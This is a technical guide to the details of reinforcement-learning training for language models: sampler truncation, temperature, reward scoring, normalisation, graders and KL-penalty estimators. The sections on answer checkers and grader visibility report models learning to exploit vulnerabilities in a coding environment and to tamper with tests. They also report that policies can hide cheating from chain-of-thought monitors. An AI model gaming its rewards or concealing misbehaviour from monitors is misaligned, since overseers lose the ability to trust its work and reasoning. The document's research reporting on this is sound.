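With top-p at 0.9, the sampler never draws "green", although the policy gives it a probability of 0.032. Weighting each sampled token by its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the sampler does not correct this. The other three tokens have a total probability of 0.968 under the policy, so the ratio is 0.968 for each of them. The weights therefore shrink the whole update by 3.2% and leave its direction unchanged.

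Wang and colleagues measured the consequences on mathematics problems with an answer key. They trained Qwen3.5-2B on groups of eight responses, sampled with top-k 20 and top-p 0.95, and counted unfinished responses as failures. The advantages in a group sum to zero across responses, but the loss is computed per token and wrong responses tended to be longer, so the average advantage per token was slightly negative, about −0.08. This flattened the policy. Entropy started at 0.3 nats and passed 0.5 at step 17, and accuracy on held-out problems fell from 46% to zero by step 50. When the training software rescaled its probabilities over the same tokens the sampler had kept, entropy stayed bounded and accuracy reached 69% by step 100. In shorter runs, weighting by the probability ratio removed only 2% of the effect.

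The size of the problem depends on the model. The effects on OLMo-3-7B-Instruct went in the same directions, but its entropy moved only about an eighth as much. On a 9-billion-parameter reasoning model, accuracy fell from 78.7% to 75.3% after ten steps with uncorrected truncation, but rose to 84.2% after ten steps with the correction. That model had already trained for 20 steps without the correction, so part of the gain may be recovery from earlier damage.

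*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) argues that truncation keeps extremely improbable tokens from becoming targets for the update. DeepSeek saves the set of tokens that survive truncation at each position and applies the same set when the training software computes its probabilities. The company reports that top-p sampling with these saved sets helped the model keep its responses in a consistent language. It is simpler not to truncate. *Stale but Stable* (2026) describes runs with temperature 1.0, top-p 1.0 and top-k −1, which turns top-k off.

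### Which temperature to train at

Wang and colleagues classified 105 technical reports, papers and open recipes, excluding recipes they had collected because of their truncating defaults. Fifty don't disclose how they sampled during training. Of the other 55, 46 used no truncation and a matching temperature, two truncated with a correction, and seven had an uncorrected mismatch. Most reports on large models are among the 50, so these counts cover public recipes, not the practices of leading companies. The settings that model developers commonly publish, such as top-p 0.95 with top-k 20, are for evaluation, and copying them into a training run creates the mismatch.

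Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA give the clearest comparison of training temperatures in *Scaling Up RL*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics, code, science questions, puzzles and instruction following, with programs scoring the responses. In a comparison early in training, a temperature of 0.6 gave higher rewards than 1.2 at first, but its reward and its accuracy on the 2024 AIME then degraded. The reward at 1.2 rose steadily and overtook it. The higher temperature also did better in a second comparison late in training, when the model was already strong. They caution that the result may depend on the model.

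Pan found a case where a lower temperature helps. He trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on school mathematics problems but copied new weights to the sampler only every 192 updates. At temperature 1.0, accuracy in all three runs reached about 81% and then collapsed just before the new weights arrived. At 0.8, all three runs stayed stable and ended at about 85%. When the sampler received new weights every 96 updates, both temperatures ended at about 86%, so the lower temperature helped by making training more tolerant of old weights, not by producing better samples. Pan kept the training software at temperature 1 and used the probability ratio as a correction weight, capped at 2. This correction can work because a lower temperature, unlike truncation, leaves every token possible. Without it, the runs at lower temperatures collapsed too, and 0.6 did worse than 0.8 wherever he tried it.

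The two studies are compatible, since Liu and colleagues tested a much lower temperature and sampled from recent weights. When the sampler uses recent weights, temperature 1.0 without truncation is the sensible starting point, and higher values are worth testing if the responses become too alike. A short test may mislead, however, because early differences are often negligible and the ranking of temperatures can flip as training progresses, according to *Exploring Multi-Temperature Strategies for Token- and Rollout-Level Control in RLVR* (2025). That paper proposes sampling each prompt at several temperatures. *Look Inward to Explore Outward* (2026) instead trains the model to choose its own temperature, and reports better reasoning and more stable training than with fixed or scheduled values.

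A single temperature may also suit one part of a response and not another. *Thyme* (2025) describes a model that reasons in words and writes code to process images. Its developers sampled the words at temperature 1.0. They sampled the code at temperature 0, which always picks the most probable token, because one wrong character can break a program. When they used the same temperature for both, most of the code failed, and the model learned to avoid writing any. The training software can't divide its logits by a temperature of 0, so a run that copies this design needs a separate rule for how the code tokens enter the loss.

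All of these comparisons used answers that a program can check. With a learned reward model, a higher temperature also produces more unusual text, for which the scores are less reliable. Huang and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 in their summarisation run and InstructGPT used 1.0, but neither choice is evidence that the other would have done worse.

### Entropy and its loss during training

Training programs usually log the entropy averaged over all tokens in a batch to measure how much the policy still explores. Entropy tends to fall during training, because when the more probable tokens also have the higher advantages, each update makes them even more probable. If entropy falls far enough, the responses to a prompt become nearly identical and their scores stop differing. Subtracting a group baseline then gives advantages of zero, so the policy learns nothing from those scores.

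Raising the temperature makes the samples more varied, but Liu and colleagues found that it only delayed the fall. *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment that sampled 16 responses to each of 2,000 mathematics problems. At higher temperatures, the model gave some wrong answers to problems it otherwise always solved, which makes those problems useful for training again. Higher temperatures had much less effect on problems it always failed. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out that varying the choice of each token, as temperature does, doesn't systematically lead to deeper exploration, such as trying a different approach.

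An entropy bonus changes the policy itself by adding α · H to the objective, where H is the policy's entropy. The weight α is hard to set. Cheng and colleagues found that the bonus helped on easy problems but made entropy grow out of control on hard ones. Liu and colleagues tried an adaptive version, which switches the bonus on and off to hold entropy near a target. They compared it with a small KL penalty (β = 0.0001) and with "clip-higher", a change from *DAPO* that lets improbable tokens gain more probability in an update. All three slowed the loss of entropy, but the adaptive bonus needed a carefully chosen target, so Liu and colleagues used the KL penalty and clip-higher together.

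Changes in entropy don't always match changes in performance. In the same study, a tighter limit on how far an update could lower a token's probability kept entropy higher without improving results. When Wang and colleagues left unfinished responses out of the loss, entropy fell from 0.30 to 0.07 nats in 100 steps, yet accuracy rose from about 46% to 65%. Entropy is most useful as a warning when it rises or falls quickly, and even then only alongside accuracy on held-out prompts. Entropy values from two runs are comparable only if the software computed both at the same temperature.

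### Where a response stops

The length limit has to fit the task. It was 53 tokens in the summarisation run and 512 in Pan's runs on school mathematics. Liu and colleagues allowed about 8,000 tokens for most of their training. Their model's responses first became shorter to fit the limit, then grew longer again as its scores improved. Doubling the limit at the end brought small gains on hard mathematics and larger gains elsewhere.

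The share of responses that hit the length limit is worth logging at every step. A high share may mean that the limit is too short for the task. In experiments by Wang and colleagues with the 2-billion-parameter model, about 30% of responses hit the 2,048-token limit. A high share may also mean that the policy no longer ends its responses reliably. In one of NVIDIA's runs, response length suddenly jumped because the model kept repeating its answer without producing an EOS token, and the researchers added a penalty for responses that didn't end properly. Reading a few of the unfinished responses will usually reveal the cause.

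### Padding, masks and dropout

GPUs process a batch as a rectangular array, so the program fills short sequences with a padding token. A mask is 1 for every response token that the policy chose, including the EOS token, and 0 for the prompt and the padding.

The padding token must be different from the EOS token. Many people use one token for both because some models come without a padding token. Supervised training then masks out the EOS token along with the padding, so the model never learns to stop. Huang and colleagues advise against sharing a token for this reason, and their trained models always learned to end their summaries.

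Prompts need padding on the left because the model predicts the next token from the last position, and padding on the right would put filler between the prompt and the response. The model also has to ignore the padding and number the positions from the first real token. Some software does this numbering automatically during generation. When Huang and colleagues passed their own position numbers to the generation function of Hugging Face's transformers library, the output collapsed.

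Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, should be off. With it on, two passes over the same text give different log-probabilities, so the KL penalty becomes unreliable and the policy appears to have changed before the first update. A quick test is to compute the log-probabilities of one batch twice with the same weights and compare them.

Each GPU process needs its own random seed, as in OpenAI's original code. If two processes share a seed and a prompt, they can produce the same response, and the duplicate adds nothing to the group.

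### What the next stage receives

For each response, the program now has the prompt and response tokens, the mask, and the generation software's log-probability for each response token. It should also record why the response stopped and, if the sampler truncated the distribution, which tokens it kept at each position.

A small example with invented numbers will run through the following stages. The policy has written four responses to one prompt at temperature 1.0 without truncation, and the length limit is three tokens. The table gives the log-ratio of each token between the policy and the reference model:

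| Response | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | EOS token |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | EOS token |
| C | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | EOS token |
| D | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | Length limit |

The policy gives the first token of A about 4.5 times the probability that the reference model gives it, since e^1.5 is 4.48, and the first token of C about 0.6 times the reference model's probability. The third token is the EOS token in A, B and C, but an ordinary token in D, where the response is cut off. All four responses fill the three positions, so there is no padding and every mask value is 1.

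## Scoring the responses

The reward model takes each prompt and its response together as input, because the quality of a response depends on the prompt. Its last layer outputs a number at every token, and the program keeps one of these numbers as the score.

### Why only the value at the EOS token counts

A language model reads from left to right, so its output at a token depends on that token and the ones before it. Only the last position takes in the complete response. The loss that trains the reward model also uses only the value at the EOS token, so the values elsewhere come from positions that the loss never corrected. Huang and colleagues printed the values that a 1-billion-parameter reward model gave along one summary. The table shows two from near the beginning and the last four:

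| Token | Value |
|---|---|
| with | −5.85 |
| for | −7.04 |
| me | −3.93 |
| alone | −1.83 |
| ? | 0.24 |
| EOS | 0.65 |

The score of this summary is 0.65. The −7.04 at "for" doesn't mean that "for" was a bad word choice. Huang and colleagues found that values before the EOS token were almost always negative for all their policies and reward models. Summing or averaging these values would mostly measure the length of the response and the outputs of untrained positions.

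To find the right position, the program looks for the first padding token after the response and steps back one. A mistake here produces no error message. In the table, reading one token early gives 0.24 and two early gives −1.83. The correct position also depends on how the reward model was trained. OpenAI's later summarisation code reads the value one token before the EOS token, as Huang and colleagues noted in an earlier study of the company's code. Either convention works if training and scoring use the same one.

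A simple test is to run the loop's scoring code on the reward model's validation comparisons and check that it reproduces the known accuracy. Padding on the left instead of the right should barely change the scores. With the 6.9-billion-parameter reward model, it changed the average score by about 0.0005. A much larger change suggests a fault in the mask or the position numbers.

### Responses without an EOS token

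A response that hits the length limit has no EOS token. The code still returns a score from the last token, but the reward model wasn't trained to make that score meaningful. The early OpenAI programs replaced it with a constant. In the 2019 style-writing tasks, each continuation had 24 tokens and needed a full stop between tokens 16 and 24. The program cut the text at the full stop and gave continuations without one a fixed score of −1. Huang and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's summarisation work used the same rule for summaries without an EOS token, and they adopted it in their reproduction. The rule gives every response a defined score and encourages the policy to finish within the limit.

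In the worked example, the reward model returns 2.0 for A, 1.0 for B, 0.0 for C and 1.5 for D. D stopped at the length limit, so the program discards the 1.5 and stores −1.0:

| Response | Ending | Value returned | Score stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | EOS token | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| B | EOS token | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| C | EOS token | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| D | Length limit | 1.5 | −1.0 |

D drops from second place to last, and the average score of the group falls from 1.125 to 0.5.

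A constant of −1 discourages unfinished responses only if finished ones usually score higher, which isn't guaranteed at the start of a run. For one Reddit post, a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model in the reproduction gave −3.4 to a summary from the supervised model, −1.7 to the human-written summary and 2.9 to a summary from a policy trained with PPO. An unfinished summary with a score of −1 would have outscored the first two. Before a run, it is worth scoring a few hundred responses from the starting policy and setting the constant below the scores of most finished ones.

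### Over-long responses in reasoning runs

The same problem is more serious in mathematics and code, where a response may be cut off thousands of tokens into a sound solution. An answer checker finds no final answer and marks it wrong. *DAPO* describes two alternatives. The first is to mask truncated responses, which leaves their tokens out of the loss. Adding this to plain GRPO raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 30% to 36%. The second is a graded penalty for a response of L tokens, added to a score of +1 for a right answer or −1 for a wrong one:

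- zero up to 16,384 tokens
- (16,384 − L) / 4,096 from there to the limit of 20,480 tokens, where it reaches −1

A correct answer of 18,432 tokens therefore scores 0.5. A correct answer at the length limit scores 0, still above the −1 for a short wrong one. With the graded penalty, added after masking and one other change, accuracy rose from 38% to 41%.

With a graded length penalty, two correct responses of different lengths get different scores. If every response in a group is correct, the scores differ only because of length, and GRPO's rescaling would turn even a small difference into large advantages. *DAPO* avoids this because it filters groups by the number of correct answers rather than by whether the scores are equal. A program that filters on the final score would keep such groups and train on their length differences alone.

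Later experiments suggest that masking helps mainly when the length limit is short. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) describes a mathematics and code run that raised the limit in stages. Masking helped at 8,000 tokens, helped less at 16,000 and made almost no difference at 24,000. At 32,000, training without it gave better results and shorter responses. The paper's explanation is that a short limit cuts off many good solutions, so punishing them adds noise, and that this noise fades as the limit rises. The model had also trained for longer by each later stage, which confounds the comparison. But *Part I* (2025), which compares several techniques for training reasoning models, reports a similar pattern. Masking helped substantially at a limit of 8,000 tokens. At 20,000, it mainly removed unproductive responses, and the policy's responses grew longer.

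*VL Norm* (2025) tested both remedies on a 3-billion-parameter model trained on CountDown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic, and neither worked. Masking produced the longest responses, probably because running over the limit was no longer penalised, and the graded penalty produced the shortest, which limited exploration. The paper proposes a rival way of handling long responses, which was a reason to look for weaknesses in these two, but the changes in length are what one would expect from the two rules.

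Whether to mask or penalise truncated responses should depend on what the limit is cutting off, which you can check by letting a sample of them continue past it. If many reach a correct answer, the limit is too short or the responses should be masked. If most are repeating themselves, a penalty is better. All of this evidence comes from rewards that a program can check. Masking also requires deciding whether the truncated responses' scores still count in the group's average, since removing a response from the loss doesn't remove it from the baseline.

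### The scale of the scores

Reward-model scores have no natural zero, and the reward models in the summarisation reproduction show how far apart two scales can be. On the same validation set, the average score and the standard deviation, averaged over four seeds, were:

| Reward model | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | 0.9 | 1.4 |
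| 6.9 billion parameters | 4.8 | 1.9 |

A score of 3 is above average for the first two models and below average for the third, so reward curves from runs with different reward models can't be compared directly.

Huang and colleagues centred the scores on the human-written summaries, as Stiennon and colleagues had, by setting a bias in the reward model's last layer. A positive score then means better than the average human summary, in the reward model's estimate. OpenAI's 2019 code also fixed the spread. It scored responses from the untuned language model, measured their mean μ and standard deviation σ, and transformed every score with a gain and a bias:

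r′ = g · r + b,  with g = 1/σ and b = −μ/σ

If the responses' raw scores averaged 3 with a standard deviation of 2, the gain is 0.5 and the bias is −1.5, so a raw score of 5 becomes 1. The code set the gain and bias this way before and after training the reward model, then kept them fixed.

Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the expected policy gradient, because that amount acts like a baseline. But it does matter wherever the program uses a fixed number. For example, if unfinished responses always get a score of −1, the shift changes how severe that penalty is relative to the other scores.

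Changing the spread has a larger effect, because it alters the balance between the score and the KL penalty. Write k for the log-ratio of a response. If the program divides the score by s and leaves β unchanged, the penalised reward is

r/s − β · k = (1/s) · (r − s · β · k)

Dividing the scores by s is equivalent to multiplying β by s, except that it also scales every reward by 1/s. If the run whitens its advantages, that step removes the 1/s factor. If Huang and colleagues had divided the scores of their largest reward model by 1.9, their β of 0.05 would have acted like 0.095 on the original scale. A value of β copied from another run therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the spread of that run's scores.

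Running normalisation changes the balance between the score and the KL penalty during training. It normalises each new batch using running estimates of the mean and standard deviation of recent scores. Suppose the standard deviation, s, falls from 2 to 1 as the policy's responses become more alike. At a constant β of 0.05, the equivalent β on the original scale falls from 0.10 to 0.05, so the penalty weakens just as the remaining gaps between scores get smaller and less reliable. Logging only the normalised scores also hides progress, since their average stays near zero however good the responses become. The logs should therefore include the raw scores and s as well.

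Clipping limits scores to a range such as −5 to 5. Once a response reaches the upper limit, drifting further to raise its score doesn't increase the reward, but the KL penalty keeps growing. This can protect a run from a few extremely high scores. However, the policy can't learn from differences among the clipped responses, and the right limits depend on the zero point. If scores are roughly bell-shaped, a limit of 5 would clip almost half of the validation scores from the 6.9-billion-parameter reward models in the table and almost none from the 2.8-billion-parameter ones.

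### The order of operations and reward whitening

The PPO code that Huang and colleagues studied and reproduced turns a response into rewards in this order:

1. Cut the response after its first EOS token and fill the rest with padding.
2. Run the reward model on the prompt and the shortened response, and take the value at the EOS token. Any gain and bias are part of the reward model, so this value is already normalised.
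3. Replace the value with −1 if the response has no EOS token.
4. Give every response token a reward equal to minus β times its log-ratio.
5. Add the score to the reward of the last token.
6. Optionally, whiten the token rewards.
7. Compute the advantages and whiten those.

The first step is necessary because the 2019 code kept sampling to a fixed length even after an EOS token. After the fifth step, the last token's reward includes the score, and every other token's reward is just the KL penalty.

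The KL penalty is therefore already included when the program whitens the rewards. For a minibatch of token rewards x with mean m and standard deviation s, the code computes

x′ = (x − m)/s + m

Normalising the combined reward means subtracting its mean, dividing by its standard deviation and adding the mean back. This scales the score and the KL penalty by the same factor, so it doesn't change the effective β, unlike normalising the score alone in the second step.

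Whitening has the side effect of adding the same constant to every token's reward, which is the second term when the formula is rearranged as x′ = x/s + m · (1 − 1/s). Ignoring the KL penalty, the worked example has 12 token rewards: 2, 1, 0 and −1 on the last tokens of the four responses, and eight zeros elsewhere. Their mean is 0.167 and their standard deviation is 0.687, so whitening turns the 2 into 2.83, the −1 into −1.53, and each zero into −0.076. All four responses lose the same amount from the constant because each has three tokens. With the same constant, a 10-token response would lose 0.76 and a 50-token response 3.8. Whitening therefore acts as a length penalty when the mean is positive and the standard deviation is below 1. If the mean is negative instead, as early in a run with low scores, whitening rewards length.

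This may explain why the summarisation policies that Huang and colleagues trained with reward whitening wrote shorter summaries than those trained without it. The GPT-3.5 judge preferred these summaries less often, but at equal length the two kinds of policy did about equally well. Huang and colleagues don't explain the difference in length, but a typical batch late in training fits the calculation. Each summary has one positive score and dozens of small KL penalties, which give a small positive mean and a standard deviation that can easily be below 1.

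The judge preferred longer summaries in general, either because it is biased towards length or because longer summaries include more of the post, so the lower win rate is not clear evidence that whitening made the summaries worse. For most runs, leaving reward whitening off is simpler. Reward whitening makes each response's reward depend on which other responses share its minibatch, and whitening the advantages already controls the size of the update. The worked example continues without reward whitening.

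### How much noise a score contains

A reward model's accuracy varies widely between types of text. The 1-billion-parameter reward models in the reproduction agreed with people on 63% of validation comparisons, but their accuracy on the separate batches of labels ranged from 51%, close to chance, to 77%. These batches included summaries from many policies that were absent from the training data. As the policy drifts during the loop, the reward model likewise has to score text unlike its training data.

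GPT-3.5 agreed more often with larger reward models, choosing the same summary from a pair about 40% of the time at 1 billion parameters, 73% at 2.8 billion and 77% at 6.9 billion. The two over-optimised policies were also at the 1-billion size. GPT-3.5 has its own biases, so these figures measure agreement between two imperfect graders, but agreement below 50% is still a warning sign. The reward models' accuracy rose with the gap between the two scores, though not closely enough to treat the gaps as reliable probabilities.

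Scoring each response with several reward models, trained from different seeds or on different data, can reduce the noise. The program can take the average of the scores or the minimum, which protects against a single model that overrates a response. If three models give a response 2.4, 2.2 and −0.4, the average is 1.4 and the minimum is −0.4. The models' scores first need a common zero point and spread, or the minimum will nearly always come from whichever model tends to give the lowest scores. An ensemble can't correct an error that all its members share. If the labellers preferred long answers, every model trained on their choices may do the same.

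### Combining several rewards

Many runs add up several rewards, each with its own weight. For example, *ReSPO* (2026) scores mathematics responses with +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and a length penalty that grows from 0 at 4,096 tokens to −1 at the limit of 8,192. The total ranges from −2 to 1. The paper rescales it to look like an accuracy, but the rescaled score runs from −0.5 to 1 and equals the true accuracy only when no response is over 4,096 tokens. A fall in the rescaled score could mean more wrong answers or just longer ones, and logging each component separately shows which.

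A component affects the ranking of responses only to the extent that its scores differ, so its influence depends on its weight times the standard deviation of its scores. The scores from an answer checker that gives +1 or −1 have a standard deviation of 1 when half the responses are correct and 0.6 when 90% are. If the program adds them to a reward-model score with a standard deviation of 1.9, the reward model has almost twice the checker's influence at first and about three times its influence once 90% of responses are correct, although the weights never change. Where correctness must come first, the program can count the reward-model score only for correct responses.

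### Errors and exploits in answer checkers

A program that checks answers also makes mistakes. It may fail to recognise a correct answer in an unexpected form, such as a decimal instead of a fraction or root. *DAPO* used a language model to rewrite its problems so that every answer is an integer. For example, a problem whose answer had the form (a + √b)/c was changed to require a + b + c. The resulting dataset has about 17,000 problems. Training and evaluation can also use different checkers, as in *ReSPO*, which used a strict check of the boxed final answer for training and another checker for its main evaluation. A gap between training and test accuracy in such a run may therefore come partly from formatting.

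Random scoring errors slow learning but don't misdirect it. If a checker gives +1 or −1, rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones, correct answers average 0.8 and wrong ones −0.9. The gap shrinks from 2 to 1.7 but still favours correct answers. Errors with a pattern are worse, because the policy can learn the pattern. If the checker always rejects decimals, the policy learns to avoid decimals, which is harmless. If it accepts programs that tamper with their own tests, the policy can learn to write such programs.

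Golechha, Black and Bloom, at the UK AI Security Institute, trained open models with reinforcement learning in a coding environment that had known vulnerabilities. They described the vulnerabilities to the models and explicitly asked them not to use them, but the models learned to exploit them anyway. An instruction in the prompt has little effect if the score rewards breaking it. A verifiable reward avoids the reward model's problem with unfamiliar text, but it is only as reliable as the program that computes it. Reading the highest-scoring responses is the most direct way to find an exploit.

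### Language models as graders

A language model can grade responses to tasks that have no single correct answer. The program gives it the prompt, the response and a rubric, a written list of criteria with points for each. A rubric for a question about medicines might give three points for naming a dangerous interaction and one for advising the reader to ask a pharmacist. The grader marks each criterion as met or not, and the program adds up the points earned and divides the total by the maximum.

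A rubric makes the grounds for a score visible and easy to change, whereas changing a reward model's preferences requires new comparisons and more training. It also gives partial credit, so the responses in a group are less likely to all get the same score. But the policy is rewarded for satisfying the grader, and it may learn to mention every criterion without giving a useful answer. The response is part of the grader's input, so claims or instructions in it can also influence the score. Averaging several scores for the same response reduces random variation but doesn't fix these weaknesses. A grader that was accurate on the starting policy's responses may not be accurate on later ones, so the only reliable check is to compare a sample of its scores with human judgments throughout the run.

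### What the grader is allowed to see

Reasoning models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before their final answer. Developers read this reasoning, or have other models monitor it, to detect misbehaviour. If the grader also reads it, the policy can raise its score by making its reasoning look better, and may continue to cheat without writing that it intends to.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Under its guidelines, automated graders should not be able to see the model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines also recommend tuning graders to penalise attempts to exploit the training environment.

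Companies have found the first rule hard to keep. OpenAI disclosed that graders had read the chain of thought in some training runs for recent models. Its analysis found no clear damage to monitoring, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, mostly agreed with that analysis in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. Anthropic reported exposing about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function while training Claude Mythos. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the same technical error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time.

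Such errors are easy to make because the chain of thought and the answer form one token sequence, and the program has to remove the chain of thought before it builds the grader's input. Saving the exact text each grader receives and searching it for reasoning would catch most of these errors. The search needs to cover every grader in a combined reward, because even one grader that receives the full response puts pressure on the reasoning.

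A grader that can't see the chain of thought can't penalise cheating that shows only there. Hiding the chain of thought also doesn't shield it from training, because the score still changes the probability of every token in the response, including the reasoning tokens. Golechha and colleagues compared two runs in which the models learned to exploit the coding environment. The reasoning matched what the model did in the run without a KL penalty, but not in the run with one. Two runs are too few to establish the cause, but they suggest that other parts of the reward can also make the chain of thought misleading.

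## Computing the KL penalty

The program now has a score for each response and a log-ratio for each token. It uses the log-ratios to compute a KL penalty, which counts against the score and helps keep the policy near the reference model. The strength of this effect depends on the coefficient β, the formula that estimates the divergence, and whether the program applies the penalty to the reward or to the loss.

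### What β means

For each prompt, one policy maximises the expected score minus β times the KL divergence:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

This policy takes the reference model's probability for each response and multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the score. Z(x) is the sum of these products over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check that π* is the optimum, solve the formula for log π_ref and substitute the result into the penalised reward:

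r − β · [ log π_θ − log π_ref ] = β · log Z − β · [ log π_θ − log π* ]

The average of the right-hand side over the policy's responses is β · log Z − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π*). Z does not depend on the policy, and the divergence has its minimum, zero, when the policy equals π*.

Nobody can compute Z in practice, since it sums over every possible output, as *Beyond Normalization* (2026) points out. It cancels in a comparison of two responses, a and b:

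π*(a) / π*(b) = [ π_ref(a) / π_ref(b) ] · exp( (r(a) − r(b)) / β )

At β = 0.1, a one-point lead in score multiplies the odds by e^10, or about 22,000. At β = 1, it multiplies them by only 2.7. Errors in the score have the same effect, so if a reward model overrates a response by half a point at β = 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of e^5, or about 148. These factors apply at the optimum. Real runs stop well before reaching it, so a small β is less dangerous in practice, but further training moves the policy closer to the optimum.

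When an answer key gives a reward of 1 or 0, the optimal policy's success rate under the formula depends only on β and the reference model's success rate. If the reference model solves a problem 1% of the time, the optimal policy solves it 99.6% of the time at β = 0.1 and 2.7% of the time at β = 1. The formula multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor, so correct responses keep the proportions they had under the reference model. Without a penalty, every policy that always answers correctly earns the same reward, including one that repeats a single memorised solution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore treats the penalty mainly as a way to choose which of these policies to train towards.

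The KL penalty subtracts β points from the score for each nat of divergence, so a one-point gain offsets the penalty for up to 10 nats at β = 0.1 and up to 1,000 nats at β = 0.001.

### Estimating the divergence from samples

The exact divergence is an average over all possible responses. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about 10^249 possible 53-token responses, so the program has to estimate the average from the few it sampled.

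Each response's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios, so the usual estimators work token by token. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared three. With k for the log-ratio of a token, log π_θ − log π_ref, they are:

- k1 = k
- k2 = k² / 2
- k3 = e^(−k) − 1 + k

k1 follows directly from the definition of KL and is unbiased, which means that it is right on average. But it is noisy, because single samples are often negative while the true divergence never is. k2 is never negative and varies less, but it is biased. k3 adds e^(−k) − 1 to k1. Since e^(−k) equals π_ref/π_θ, its average over the policy's own tokens is Σ π_θ · (π_ref/π_θ) = 1, so the added term averages zero and k3 remains unbiased. It is never negative either.

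Schulman tested the estimators on pairs of bell curves with a known divergence. The table gives bias and standard deviation as multiples of the true value:

| Estimator | Bias, true KL 0.005 | Standard deviation, true KL 0.005 | Bias, true KL 0.5 | Standard deviation, true KL 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| k2 | 0.002 | 1.42 | 0.25 | 1.73 |
| k3 | 0 | 1.42 | 0 | 1.7 |

At a divergence of 0.005, reducing the typical error to 10% takes about 40,000 samples with k1 and about 200 with k3. At 0.5, it takes 400 with k1 and 290 with k3, so most of k3's advantage disappears as the distributions move apart.

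The worked example gives the following totals for the four responses:

| Response | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 1.75 | 1.20 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| C | −1.0 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| D | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Average | 1.0 | 0.69 | 0.52 |

k1 and k3 are both unbiased, yet their averages differ by a factor of two. Four responses are simply too few to measure the divergence. The policy gives C less probability than the reference model does, so k1 is negative for C, while k2 and k3 are positive. Some code removes negative values. AlpacaFarm, an open RLHF code base, sets them to zero, which reduces the variance but adds bias, according to *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023). In the example this would raise the average of k1 from 1.0 to 1.25.

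k3 has a weakness of its own. A token that the policy makes much rarer than the reference model does can dominate the estimate. With a log-ratio of −5, k3 is 142, while at +5 it is 4. k3 is also unbiased only on tokens sampled from the distribution that the program scores, as the documentation for PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* warns. If the sampler used top-p or a different temperature, the result is still positive but estimates neither KL divergence.

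A more precise option is to compute the divergence between the two models' complete next-token distributions at each position of the sampled response and sum the results. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* proposes a Rao–Blackwellised estimator of this type, which replaces a sampled quantity with its exact average wherever possible. It uses far more memory than k1 because it needs the probabilities of the whole vocabulary at every position, while k1 needs only one number from each model.

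### Why a correct estimate can give a wrong gradient

The program needs the penalty's gradient as well as its value, and an estimator that is right about one can be wrong about the other. Changing the weights affects the average of an estimate k̂ in two ways. It changes the value of k̂ for each response, because the formula contains π_θ, and it changes which responses the policy samples:

∇E[ k̂ ] = E[ ∇k̂ ] + E[ k̂ · ∇log π_θ ]

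Programs usually compute only one of these terms. If the penalty is part of the reward, the program treats it as a fixed number and gets the second term. If the penalty is part of the loss, automatic differentiation gives the first term, because it cannot differentiate through the random choice of tokens. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) works out the consequences for penalties in the loss and identifies the problem in the published pseudocode for GRPO and in popular open-source code.

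For k1, the gradient inside the first term is ∇log π_θ, which averages to zero by the same identity that keeps baselines from biasing the gradient. Adding k1 to the reward therefore gives the complete gradient. Putting k1 in the loss has no effect on average and only adds noise. There it acts like an advantage of −β on every sampled token, so with a truncated sampler its gradient would not average to zero and would push entropy up.

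For k3, the first term works out as follows:

E[ ∇k3 ] = E[ ∇log π_θ ] − E[ (π_ref/π_θ) · ∇log π_θ ]

= 0 − Σ_y π_ref(y) · ∇log π_θ(y)

= ∇KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ)

Putting k3 in the loss makes the update reduce KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ) instead of KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref). If k3 is in the reward instead, the penalty's gradient is ∇KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) − ∇KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), where only the first term is correct. The two terms nearly cancel when the models are close, and the resulting update can move the policy away from the reference model.

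The earlier two-token example, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 under the reference model and 0.8 and 0.2 under the policy, shows this in numbers. The table gives the average gradient of the penalty for the first token's logit. A positive value means that the update lowers the logit and brings the policy back towards the reference model:

| Estimator | In the reward | In the loss |
|---|---|---|
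| k1 | 0.222 (correct) | 0 |
| k2 | −0.049 | 0.222 (correct) |
| k3 | −0.078 | 0.300 |

k3 in the reward has the wrong sign because it charges 0.10 for the first token and 0.58 for the second, which the policy has already made too rare. Charging a token in the reward makes it rarer still. k1 avoids this by paying a bonus of 0.92 for the second token. The two entries for k3 add up to the correct 0.222, so a program can also use k3 in both places at once.

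k2 is the reverse of k3, a biased estimate with a correct gradient when it is in the loss. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) combines the two, reporting k3's value and using k2's gradient.

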